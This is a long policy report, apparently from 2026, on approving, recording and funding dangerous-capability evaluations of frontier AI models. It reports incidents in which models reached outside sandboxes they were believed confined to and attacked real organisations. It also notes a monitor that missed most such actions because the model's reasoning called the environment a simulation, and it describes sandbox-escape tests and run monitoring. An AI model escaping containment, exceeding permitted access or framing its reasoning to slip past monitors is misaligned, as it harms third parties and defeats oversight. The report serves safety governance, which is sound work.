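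The approval may be less demanding than it sounds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes full safety cases as something the company is still working towards. Raj doesn't say who approves them or whether one can cover many runs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often staff have used it to stop a job. The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene, so the system would have shortened the two and a half hours in September only if that decision had come sooner.

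### What Anthropic paused and now requires

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal that it had paused some training after such incidents. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of cyber evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments were awaiting human review.

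Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access by default, and evaluators verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
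- Evaluators confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it.
- The prompt sets out the permitted targets and actions as instructions. For example, it tells the model not to use the internet rather than claiming that there is no connection.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and ends the run if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

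Most of these are technical conditions, so an evaluator who meets them doesn't need anyone's permission to start. The exception is a test that needs the internet, where Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This is close to an approval requirement, although Anthropic doesn't name who makes the final decision or set a deadline for it.

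Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task that the model can't solve within the rules. An approver could ask for the result of such a test before giving a model with reduced safeguards access to a real network.

### How a workable gate could operate

The approval procedure below is a proposal that borrows from the companies' rules, which don't by themselves set out how to approve a single evaluation run.

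The evaluator submits a short request stating the purpose of the run, the exact model version, the budget, the containment, the stopping conditions and how the results will be handled. The purpose should include the decision that the result will inform. If the developer would apply the same safeguards whatever the score, the approver can reasonably ask why the run is necessary.

Different people should judge different parts of the decision. The head of evaluations can approve spending. A security officer who doesn't report to the evaluation team checks containment and can block a run until it is safe. If the run involves any of the hazards listed earlier, a safety board makes the final decision. The manager responsible for the model's release can give evidence to the board but has no vote.

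Approvers could have two working days to answer a request that is only about money, and five to answer a request for a hazardous run. If nobody answers in time, the spending request counts as approved. The request for a hazardous run goes automatically to a more senior official, because a missed deadline should not start or cancel a dangerous test.

An approval could last 30 days or until the budget runs out, whichever comes first. The evaluator needs fresh approval to use a different model version, raise the budget, add a tool or network connection, train the model further, or show the results to more people. Restarting a crashed machine with the same settings needs only a new containment check.

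Anyone involved, or an automated monitor, should be able to stop a run, but only the body that approved the run should be able to restart it after a security alert. Approval to start can't cover everything an agent may do over several days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions.

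### A sample request

Suppose a model has done well enough on tier 2 cyber tasks to trigger a tier 3 evaluation. The team wants to make 30 attempts at each of three simulated network attacks. The figures are invented, apart from the 20% allowance for monitoring, which is OpenAI's estimate.

| Item | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the model can complete a network attack alone. A success means strong cyber safeguards before release. |
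| Model version | Checkpoint 14, trained further to remove refusals |
| Attempts | Up to 90, with a cap of 100 million tokens each |
| Budget | $60,000: $18,000 for tokens, $3,600 for monitoring, $4,400 for machines, $10,000 for the further training and $24,000 for 240 hours of staff time |
| Containment | Sandbox with no internet access; model weights stay on a restricted cluster |
| Stopping conditions | One verified success ends the attempts at that network; any contact outside the sandbox ends the whole run |
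| Results | Six named people may read the transcripts; the safety board gets a summary; the security team deletes the modified weights after 60 days unless the board extends the period |

The token budget, based on an estimated 9 billion tokens at $2 per million, is less than a third of the total cost. An approver who looked only at the compute bill would therefore miss most of the cost.

The head of evaluations accepts the budget on the first day. The security officer finds two problems. One of the invented target companies shares its name with a real website, as happened in one of Anthropic's incidents. The prompt also claims that the model has no internet access, instead of telling it not to use the internet. The team changes the name and rewrites the prompt. Engineers also confirm that each attack has a working solution.

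On the fourth day, a supervised escape test finds no way out of the sandbox. The board approves the run on the fifth day, on condition that someone with authority to stop it is on duty at all times.

After 40 attempts, the model has completed one of the three attacks. An engineer asks to switch to checkpoint 16, which seems stronger, and to double the token cap. Both changes need new approval. Meanwhile, the team can finish the attempts already approved, and the verified success is enough for the developer to start preparing the stronger safeguards.

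If the model had failed all 30 attempts at one network, its success rate there could still plausibly be as high as 9.5%, by the formula in the previous section. The board should know this before it approves the budget, so that nobody later presents 30 failures as proof that the model is safe.

### Objections to gates

#### Delay

Approval takes time, and evaluators often have only a few weeks before a release. OpenAI says its stricter security requirements have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If every evaluation had to wait five days, teams would run fewer of them.

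Pre-approved budgets avoid most of the delay caused by waiting for approval. At the start of each quarter, the board could approve a sum of money and a set of standard environments. An evaluator could then start any run that stays within both, once someone has checked the containment. Teams can also prepare tasks while a larger request is under review.

The remaining delay is worthwhile only if the gate prevents enough incidents. Suppose 30 runs a year go to the board and each wait costs $20,000, for a total of $600,000 a year. If an incident costs $10 million in paused work and repairs, the gate breaks even if it prevents one about every 17 years. Nobody knows how many it would prevent, and the incidents described above suggest that most of the benefit would come from the checks it requires rather than from the signature.

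#### Routine sign-off

People who approve hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's experience with training environments gives some grounds for this worry. Its automated monitors flagged faulty environments for a person to judge, but by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could fix or remove them. Reviewers dismissed some real faults as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use.

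The board should receive fewer requests so that it can review each one more carefully. If three members each spend an hour on 200 requests a year, they use 600 hours in total. If pre-approved budgets cover 170 of those requests, each member can spend six hours on each of the remaining 30, and the total is 540 hours. The board could also receive an occasional test request with a deliberate fault in its containment plan, to check whether anyone notices.

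#### Splitting runs

If spending above $50,000 needs approval, a team that wants $180,000 can avoid review by submitting four requests for $45,000 each. The developer can prevent this by adding up everything spent on the same base model and capability over the previous 90 days. The second request then brings the total to $90,000 and goes to an approver. But a $500 repeat test may also need approval because of earlier spending, so it is better to approve the whole series at the start.

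Splitting a run doesn't let a team avoid the other conditions, which apply to runs of any size. A $10 attempt with an internet connection needs approval even if it is the only attempt.

#### Refusing tests with unwelcome results

The most serious objection to requiring approval is that it gives managers a respectable way to avoid bad news. A high score can delay a release and oblige the developer to pay for safeguards. A manager who expects a high score can refuse approval by saying that the test is too expensive or that the sandbox isn't ready, and it may be hard to prove otherwise.

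If a manager refuses to approve an expensive test, the developer should record "capability not ruled out" and apply the safeguards that a high score would require. The manager then can't avoid those safeguards by refusing the test. This only works if senior managers can't release the model without the safeguards.

The rules can also limit the grounds for refusing a run to cost, containment, the handling of results, or a demonstration that the result would not affect any decision. An expected high score should never be a reason to refuse. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes a similar rule from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

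An evaluator whose request is refused should be able to appeal to someone outside the release team's chain of command and get an answer within five days. That person shouldn't overrule a security officer who has found a real vulnerability in the sandbox, but could require managers to fix it by a set date or move the test to a safer site.

### Who should approve?

| Approver | Advantage | Weakness | Suitable decisions |
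|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | Fast, and knows the tests | Checks its own work | Runs within a pre-approved budget and a standard environment |
| Developer's safety board | Can weigh cost, hazard and release plans together | Works for a company that wants to release the model | Hazardous runs and large increases in budget |
| Outside body | Less commercial pressure | Depends on the developer for access | Appeals, and checks on refused tests |
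| Government | Legal authority, and may hold secret information about threats | May be slow, and may lack staff who know the model | Physical work that needs a licence, and findings that affect national security |

The evaluation team is the natural choice to approve routine runs, but it may not notice its own mistakes. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar points out that the company's earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar concludes that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

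A safety board is further from the daily work but still inside the company. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. A developer that requires such a board's approval for a run should at least let the board block a hazardous run without anyone else's agreement. But the power to cancel a required test needs outside scrutiny.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire more access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these outside bodies will see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including unreleased models and training data. ITPro and thezvi describe their task as investigating and reporting, not approving individual runs. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An outside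 body with limited access could still decide an appeal if the rules required the developer to give it the full request and the reasons for refusal.

However, a test site run by an independent organisation can still be unsafe. Anthropic's three incidents happened in an outside evaluator's environment, and AISI, which is part of the British government, had an accident of its own. So someone besides the people running a hazardous test should approve its containment.

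Governments have so far acted mainly as testers. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before its release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide capability limits left open who would enforce them and what part governments would play.

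Requiring a government permit for every expensive run would probably do more harm than good, because officials would get too many routine requests, just as a company board would, and would know less about the models. A government could instead require developers to have their own approval step, inspect how they use it, and make the final decision when a company refuses a test that bears on national security.

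## How should evaluation runs and spending be recorded?

An approved request sets out what a run is supposed to do, but the developer also needs an account of what happened, what it cost and where the evidence is. An evaluation ledger records the purpose, settings, approval, cost and result of every evaluation run. No published standard describes one in full, so the fields below are a proposal that draws on formats evaluators already use.

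Budget holders can use a ledger to control spending. For example, the rule against splitting a run into small requests works only if someone can add up what teams have already spent on the same base model.

Readers need the same record to interpret a score. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU in one evaluation and 48.8 in another because the evaluators used different software. They also reran some public HELM tests and found that the Pythia model's official zeros on one reasoning test came from empty answers. In their own run, the model answered and scored low but above zero. On a dangerous-capability test, such a zero could be a false negative that someone would notice only by reading the stored answers.

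Stored results also save other evaluators money. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for overlapping tests of the same models because earlier evaluators had published only a single accuracy figure.

Finally, when someone discovers a fault in a test environment, staff can look up which past runs used it.

### The fields and a sample entry

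The table shows a finished ledger entry for the invented network-attack request in the previous section.

| Field | Why it matters | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Run number and purpose | Links the run to a request and a decision | Run 417: can the model complete a network attack alone? |
| Model version | Another version may behave differently | Checkpoint 14, trained further to remove refusals, on the restricted cluster |
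| Task set | Evaluators fix and replace tasks over time | Simulated networks A, B and C, version 2 |
| Scaffold | Affects both score and cost | Internal agent software, version 3.2, with a command line |
| Network access | Identifies runs that could have reached outside systems | None; connection tests before and during each attempt found no route out |
| Token limit and tokens used | Shows whether the limit may have caused a failure | 100 million per attempt; 6 billion used in total |
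| Attempts | Determines how much a series of failures can prove | 70 of 90 approved: 10 at A, 30 at B, 30 at C |
| Price on the day | Lets readers recalculate the cost later | Average of $2.20 per million tokens, after caching discounts |
| Machine and staff time | Covers costs that a token bill leaves out | 1,760 machine-hours and 280 staff hours |
| Approver | Shows who accepted the cost and the hazard | Head of evaluations, security officer and safety board (with names), 9 March |
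| Reason for stopping | Separates a completed search from one cut short | A: verified success. B and C: no approved attempts left |
| Result | Gives the finding and its limits | A: solved on the tenth attempt. B and C: not solved, but not ruled out |
| Location of logs | Lets someone check the other fields | Restricted store, folder 417, kept for two years; six named readers |

The logs should also record why each attempt stopped. Of the 69 failures in this example, 50 reached the token limit, 15 ended when the model gave up, and 4 ended when a practice network crashed. Two of the crashes were on network B and two on network C, which leaves 28 failures on each that did not end in a crash. The model's success rate on either network could therefore plausibly be about 10%, even at this token limit.

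Evaluators should specify which tokens a recorded total includes. McFadyen and colleagues counted the input, output and reasoning tokens of the model under test, but not those of a model that graded its answers. They also reran any attempt in which a single call to the model hit a 90-minute timeout. A ledger should list the tokens used by graders and discarded attempts on separate lines, because the developer pays for them even if they don't affect the score.

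The entry should open when the evaluator submits the request, so that refused and abandoned runs appear too. If staff recorded only finished runs, a team could repeat a test and enter only the lowest score. For the same reason, nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. Batzner and colleagues follow this rule in their public collection of results, where contributors can correct or retract a record without erasing the original.

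### Planned, committed and actual spending

Planned spending is the estimate the approvers accepted. Committed spending is everything the developer has paid, ordered or reserved. Actual spending covers only what the run has used so far. The table shows all three after 40 attempts in the sample run, then the final cost. Figures are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Item | Planned | Committed after 40 attempts | Actual after 40 attempts | Final cost |
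|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $18,000 | $12,000 | $7,600 | $13,200 |
| Monitoring | $3,600 | $2,400 | $1,500 | $2,600 |
| Machines | $4,400 | $4,400 | $2,000 | $4,400 |
| Further training | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff | $24,000 | $24,000 | $15,000 | $28,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $52,800 | $36,100 | $58,200 |

After 40 attempts, $23,900 of the planned budget is unspent, but only $7,200 is uncommitted because the developer has already reserved the machines and assigned the staff. The remaining attempts will need most of that $7,200. A manager who compared only the plan with actual spending would wrongly think that the full $23,900 was available for another run.

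The final figures also show why the ledger should include staff costs. Tokens cost $4,800 less than planned, partly because one success ended the attempts at network A early. Staff cost $4,000 more than planned because they had to repair the practice networks and read long transcripts. The run came in only $1,800 under budget.

### How Anthropic searched its past runs

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows why evaluators should keep their logs. The company generally stores traces of its benchmark evaluations, which show what the model wrote and did (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). On 23 July, staff began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. They had found three incidents by the next day, and on 27 July they contacted the evaluation partner and the organisations affected. The two organisations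 they managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Those incidents involved only six runs. A random check of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, also warns that spot checks for cheating can miss rare behaviour. It recommends using AI tools to help review transcripts, since people can't read them all.

In Anthropic's first search, an AI agent selected the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR, and those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

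A field for network access could have made the first search a simple lookup, but only if it recorded the result of a connection test, as the sample entry does. Both companies wrongly believed that the environment was offline, so an entry based on their belief would have been wrong.

The logs should also keep a model's reasoning separate from its actions. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of Claude Mythos 5's attack, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning described the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

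### A receipt for every evaluation

A customer who hires an outside evaluator can't search the evaluator's records, so an opinion column in SC Media proposes that every evaluation produce a "receipt". This dated record would list the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared the environment, and an identifier for the stored evidence.

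The column would also give customers two contractual rights. An evaluator that finds a serious fault would have to warn every customer whose runs used the faulty system, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. A customer could also ask the evaluator to check past runs against the faulty configuration. The case for these rights is strong because Irregular, the partner in Anthropic's incidents, traced its customers' public disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario.

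Software can fill in most of a receipt, so receipts should add little work for an evaluator that already keeps logs. Once someone had discovered the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's models exploited in July, receipts could have helped staff find every run that used the same vulnerable software, but they would not have revealed the flaw itself.

### What existing formats record

Inspect's logs cover most of the technical fields. According to Batzner and colleagues, they record the task, dataset, model, software versions and start time, along with a trace of each attempt. They also record limits, sandbox settings, token use, errors and why an attempt stopped. Batzner and colleagues mention no field for the approver, staff time or the decision that the run informs, so a developer would have to add those.

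The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records spending better. Hugging Face credits it with tracking costs centrally and plotting accuracy against cost, which shows when a cheaper agent does just as well. Its logs have also helped with checking results, as they revealed leaked data in one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark, which the team removed in December 2025. But the two very different costs for what may be the same GAIA run, described earlier, show that a dollar total is hard to use without the prices and discounts behind it. The leaderboard compares agents, so it does not need to track approvals or commitments.

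Batzner and colleagues propose Every Eval Ever, a common format for results from many sources. Version 0.2.2 has sections for the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores, with an optional file for individual answers. The project's software can convert Inspect logs, and by May 2026 its collection of results covered 22,235 models.

The format accepts incomplete records, which helps the collection grow but leaves large gaps. The service or software that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of rows. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the maximum number of tokens. Batzner and colleagues say future work should make it easier to work out cost from the format. In the *Review summary* from EvalEval, the coalition behind the project, reviewers disagree about whether two runs of one model with different settings would share an identifier. A ledger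 can avoid this problem by giving every run a new number.

STREAM is a checklist for public reports, meant to give outsiders enough information to judge how rigorous a test was. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out version 1, which has 28 criteria in six categories for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities. It doesn't cover cyber evaluations, and a developer can't use it to manage a budget because it applies to the published report rather than to each run.

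The US guidance, AI 800-2, is voluntary and still a draft. It is about choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the initial public draft of 30 January 2026, and the comment period ended on 31 March. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft covers an agent's scaffold, its stopping conditions, and its budget in tokens, time and money. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy. Evaluators can measure reliability only if they keep the result of every attempt.

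AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, so it gives little guidance on recording expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluation bodies, also leaves out red-teaming, as well as tests of agents, for which it refers readers to AI 800-2 and METR's protocol, among other sources.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

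Suppose a developer announces that its model failed a set of cyber tasks. To tell whether the evaluators tested the model thoroughly or only quickly, an outsider needs to know the number of attempts and the token limit, which any capped result should include, as well as which tools the model had and whether the evaluators had removed its refusals.

Publishing the full logs could make a working attack public, along with prompts and a scaffold that could help someone repeat it. It could also leak test questions and expose victims. Anthropic published a transcript of Mythos 5's attack but withheld others to protect the organisations affected. Full logs could also reveal commercial secrets, such as negotiated token prices, computing capacity and plans for unreleased models.

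The amount of effort a success took is usually less sensitive than the method used. An attacker might learn something from the number of tokens, but AISI has already published such figures for its practice networks, and defenders need them to judge who could afford an attack. The case for withholding them is stronger if the success was against real software or brought someone closer to a biological weapon.

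*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with STREAM, notes that several companies already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. It argues that publishing more detail would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods, which is a good reason not to rely on private disclosure alone.

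A public summary by tier could give outsiders most of what they need without revealing how the evaluators elicited the capability. The table shows such a summary for the same invented model.

| Tier | Runs | Most effort per task | Failures that reached the token limit | Spending | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 finished | 1 attempt, 64,000 tokens | 2% | Under $10,000 | High score; sent to tier 2 |
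| 2 | 2 finished | 5 attempts, 2.5 million tokens each | 40% | Under $10,000 | High score; sent to tier 3 |
| 3 | 1 finished, 1 refused | 30 attempts, 100 million tokens each | 72% | $50,000 to $100,000 | Solved one of three networks; others not ruled out |
| 4 | None | None | None | None | Not tested |

A reader can see that the tier 3 failures are weak evidence of safety and that someone refused a further run. Spending appears only in broad ranges, so a competitor can't work out the price per token. For a biological test, the developer could also publish only the overall finding, without saying which tasks the model solved.

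The main weakness of a summary is that outsiders have to trust it. A developer could let an independent evaluator choose entries from the full ledger and compare them with the logs. It could also publish a checksum for each log, a short code computed from the log's contents that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the log. Every Eval Ever already has a field for one. But a checksum can't reveal a run that nobody entered in the ledger, so the evaluator should also compare the ledger with the developer's computing records to find any spending that has no entry.

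## Who should pay for evaluations and control the budget?

The amount of testing depends on who pays for it, so a complete ledger can still record very little testing. The developer usually pays. It owns the model and the computers, and it employs many of the people who know how to get the most out of the model. It earns money from the model only after releasing it, and a low score on a dangerous-capability test removes one obstacle to release.

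This conflict can affect the result even if everyone is honest. If a manager halves the elicitation budget, the model will probably score lower, and readers may not be able to tell whether the cause was the model or the budget.

A developer could pay the full cost of a test while someone else chooses the tasks, sets the token limits and publishes the result. When the developer does everything, outsiders have to take the settings on trust. OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored below 2%, but Open Philanthropy points out that OpenAI ran the test itself, used much more inference compute and had access to the benchmark. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a high score on a mathematics test. A developer running its own test of weapons skills would have the same control over the settings but would prefer a low score.

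### Four ways to pay

| Arrangement | Best case | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Tests the model throughout training, with full access | Works for the company that wants to release the model | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Outside evaluator with free access or credits | Chooses its own tests and has no product to sell | Needs the developer's permission to test | METR |
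| Government institute | Has public money and may hold secret information about threats | Depends on politicians for money and on developers for access | AISI and its US counterpart |
| Pooled or philanthropic fund | Pays once for tests that many evaluators can use | Has no power to make a developer cooperate | Open Philanthropy's grants |

#### Developers' own teams

In November 2026, Business Standard reported that much safety testing still took place inside AI companies. In-house teams can find a problem during training and help fix it before release, but an outside team that arrives a few weeks before launch mostly finds problems too late for the company to fix them.

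Small technical choices can also compromise independence. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's November paper on evaluations warns that AI graders sometimes favour models from the company that made the grader. In a capability test, that bias would raise the score and cause a false alarm. In a test of whether a model behaves safely, it would make the company's model look safer than it is.

#### Outside evaluators

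METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and compute credits. An evaluator that charged a fee might soften a report to win the next contract. Refusing the fee removes that pressure, but the evaluator still has to worry about losing access to the developer's models.

Credits also cover only part of the work. In the sample request for a network-attack evaluation, tokens made up $18,000 of a $60,000 budget, so an evaluator with free tokens would still need $42,000. The evaluator can't use credits to pay a biologist or to run a rival developer's model. If the developer sells tokens at a profit, credits cost it less than their face value.

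A regulator can pay evaluators instead. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the European Commission gave contracts to METR, the testing company EquiStamp and Epoch AI in late 2025. Their work concerns "loss of control", in which an AI system escapes human oversight, and includes tools to help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and it needs their cooperation. Because METR advises the Commission, which can fine these companies, they might become more careful about what they show METR.

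#### Government institutes

AISI reports that it has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. This funding pays for research and grants as well as evaluations.

In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period, and the money would add £40 million a year if spread over three years but only £20 million a year if spread over six. The technology trade body techUK had requested the increase and welcomed it in *Budget Bytes*.

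The American institute is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Estimates of the gap with AISI vary. An Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while in July Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times the American institute's.

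At METR's 2024 ceiling of $2 million for one round of tests, $10 million would pay for five rounds a year, each covering one family of risks, with nothing left for other work. Salaries are also a problem. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the experts the institute needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

Congress may provide more. In July, Rep. Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the institute permanently in law offered $20 million a year, though he thought it would need closer to $100 million. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a House bill he co-wrote would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The bill's supporters hoped to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January, but it was not yet law in late November.

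More money wouldn't by itself make the institute independent. Transformer reports that the White House removed the institute's new director in April after four days, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer, and that in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments. By November it still had no permanent head, and officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three senior staff. ABC News reports a hope that closer ties with the White House could bring the institute more prominence and funding, but critics fear that officials might alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

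AISI seems to have more effect on what developers do than its American counterpart. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American institute found. This is a rough measure, because companies may not publish every problem an institute finds. Both institutes rely on companies to let them test models before release, and neither can order a developer to act on its findings.

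Public bodies can also come to depend on developers' gifts. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its job is to detect biological threats rather than evaluate models, so the conflict of interest is limited. If an evaluation institute relied as heavily on credits, a developer could weaken it by withdrawing them.

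#### Pooled and philanthropic funds

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. One such grant can help several evaluators. The British and American institutes used benchmarks funded through an earlier call, including LAB-Bench and the cyber benchmark Cybench, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, so neither institute had to pay to build those tasks from scratch.

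The drawback of grants is that they end. Tests become less informative as models improve, and a fund that pays to build a benchmark may not pay to replace its questions three years later.

Developers can contribute to a pool as well. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes AISI's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. The fund supports research on keeping AI systems under control, but a similar fund could pay for dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer would have less influence over a pool than over an evaluator it paid directly, as long as it had no say in which models the pool tested.

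### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a rule on evaluation budgets. Under the code, developers should give their evaluation teams adequate compute, staff and time, including enough compute for long runs and repeats. Signing the code is voluntary, but EU law requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models.

The code sets no sum of money, so its requirement depends on how "adequate" is interpreted. If a developer limited attempts at "The Last Ones" to 2.5 million tokens, it would be hard to call that budget adequate, because it is far below what any model in AISI's study needed to finish.

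| Rule or promise | What it asks for | Is it binding? | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Adequate compute, staff and time for evaluators | Voluntary to sign, but backed by a legal duty to evaluate | In use, with no fixed minimum budget |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | A legal duty, from 2028 | Not yet due |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outside evaluators working inside developers | No | OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations |
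| White House commitments | Internal evaluations, outside audits and oversight by company boards | No | No announced plan for monitoring them |
| American AI Security Act | Government review before release | Only if Congress passes it | Introduced on 10 November |

SB 315 would make outside audits a regular cost of business. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own policy could approve one whose policy required very little testing. The audits would be more useful if the auditor could also judge whether the tests were strong enough to support the company's claims.

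Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges on embedded evaluators in September 2026. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. This would solve several problems that money can't, such as outsiders not knowing which tests the developer decided not to run. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organisations are a partial start, because of the limits on access described earlier. It also matters who pays the embedded evaluators, because if the developer can end their funding as soon as it dislikes a report, they are in much the same position as its employees.

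TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the White House commitments, which AI companies also signed in September. ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor them.

A small budget could undermine the strict review rule in the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The review could last 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway. An agency without enough staff would therefore let models be released before it had finished reviewing them.

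### Should there be a minimum spend?

A spending floor would require developers to spend at least a fixed percentage of some larger cost, such as training compute, on evaluations. It is attractive because an auditor can check it. If a developer spends $300 million on training and the floor is 1%, the auditor looks for at least $3 million of evaluation spending. A company that had planned to spend $100,000 would have to spend far more, and competitors couldn't gain an advantage by cutting their testing to almost nothing.

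But training cost doesn't reliably indicate how much testing a model needs. If a better method produces an equally capable model for $150 million, the floor falls to $1.5 million even though the danger is the same. Further training can also add a dangerous skill at little cost, so the floor for a specialised cyber model might be very small.

A spending floor also rewards waste. In Kapoor and colleagues' web-browsing tests, one combination of model and scaffold cost nine times as much as another that scored slightly higher, so it would count for nine times as much towards a floor. If a developer could count its own tokens at list price, and tokens that sell for $3 cost it $1 to produce, it could meet a $3 million floor with $1 million of resources. If only compute counted, the floor would not help fund laboratory trials, where much of the cost is people's time.

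A regulator could instead require a level of evidence. For example, before claiming that a model can't complete a certain network attack, a developer might have to show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below about 5% under stated conditions. That takes 59 runs without a success. At $168 per run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range, the runs would cost about $9,900. If prices halved, the same evidence would cost half as much.

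An evidence requirement is harder to write and to check. It has to specify the tools, the token limit and how thoroughly evaluators must remove refusals. Otherwise, a developer could collect 59 failures from a badly equipped model. For many biological risks, nobody knows how to set an equivalent number. A single laboratory trial with few successes can leave a wide range of possible effects, as Hong and colleagues' did, and requiring a narrow range could make the trial unaffordable.

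The evidence requirement still seems the better main rule, because it concerns what the developer knows rather than what it spent. Small minimum requirements, such as a number of staff or a period of outside access, could support it where neglect is easiest to hide. A developer that met these minimums but not the evidence requirement would still have to treat the capability as not ruled out.

### Cheap tests or deep ones?

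Even a well-funded team has to choose between testing many models lightly and testing a few thoroughly. In the earlier screening example, a full test costs $500,000 and a screening test costs $5,000. The screening test flags, on average, 11 of 40 model versions, including 3.8 of the 4 dangerous ones.

Suppose the developer has only $3 million for the year. If it skipped the cheap tests and ran six full tests on versions chosen at random, it would find 0.6 dangerous versions on average. If it instead spent $200,000 on cheap tests for all 40 versions and ran five full tests on flagged ones, it would find about 1.7, nearly three times as many, and have $300,000 left.

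The reverse mistake is to spend the whole budget on cheap tests, which would flag suspicious models but leave no money to find out which ones are dangerous.

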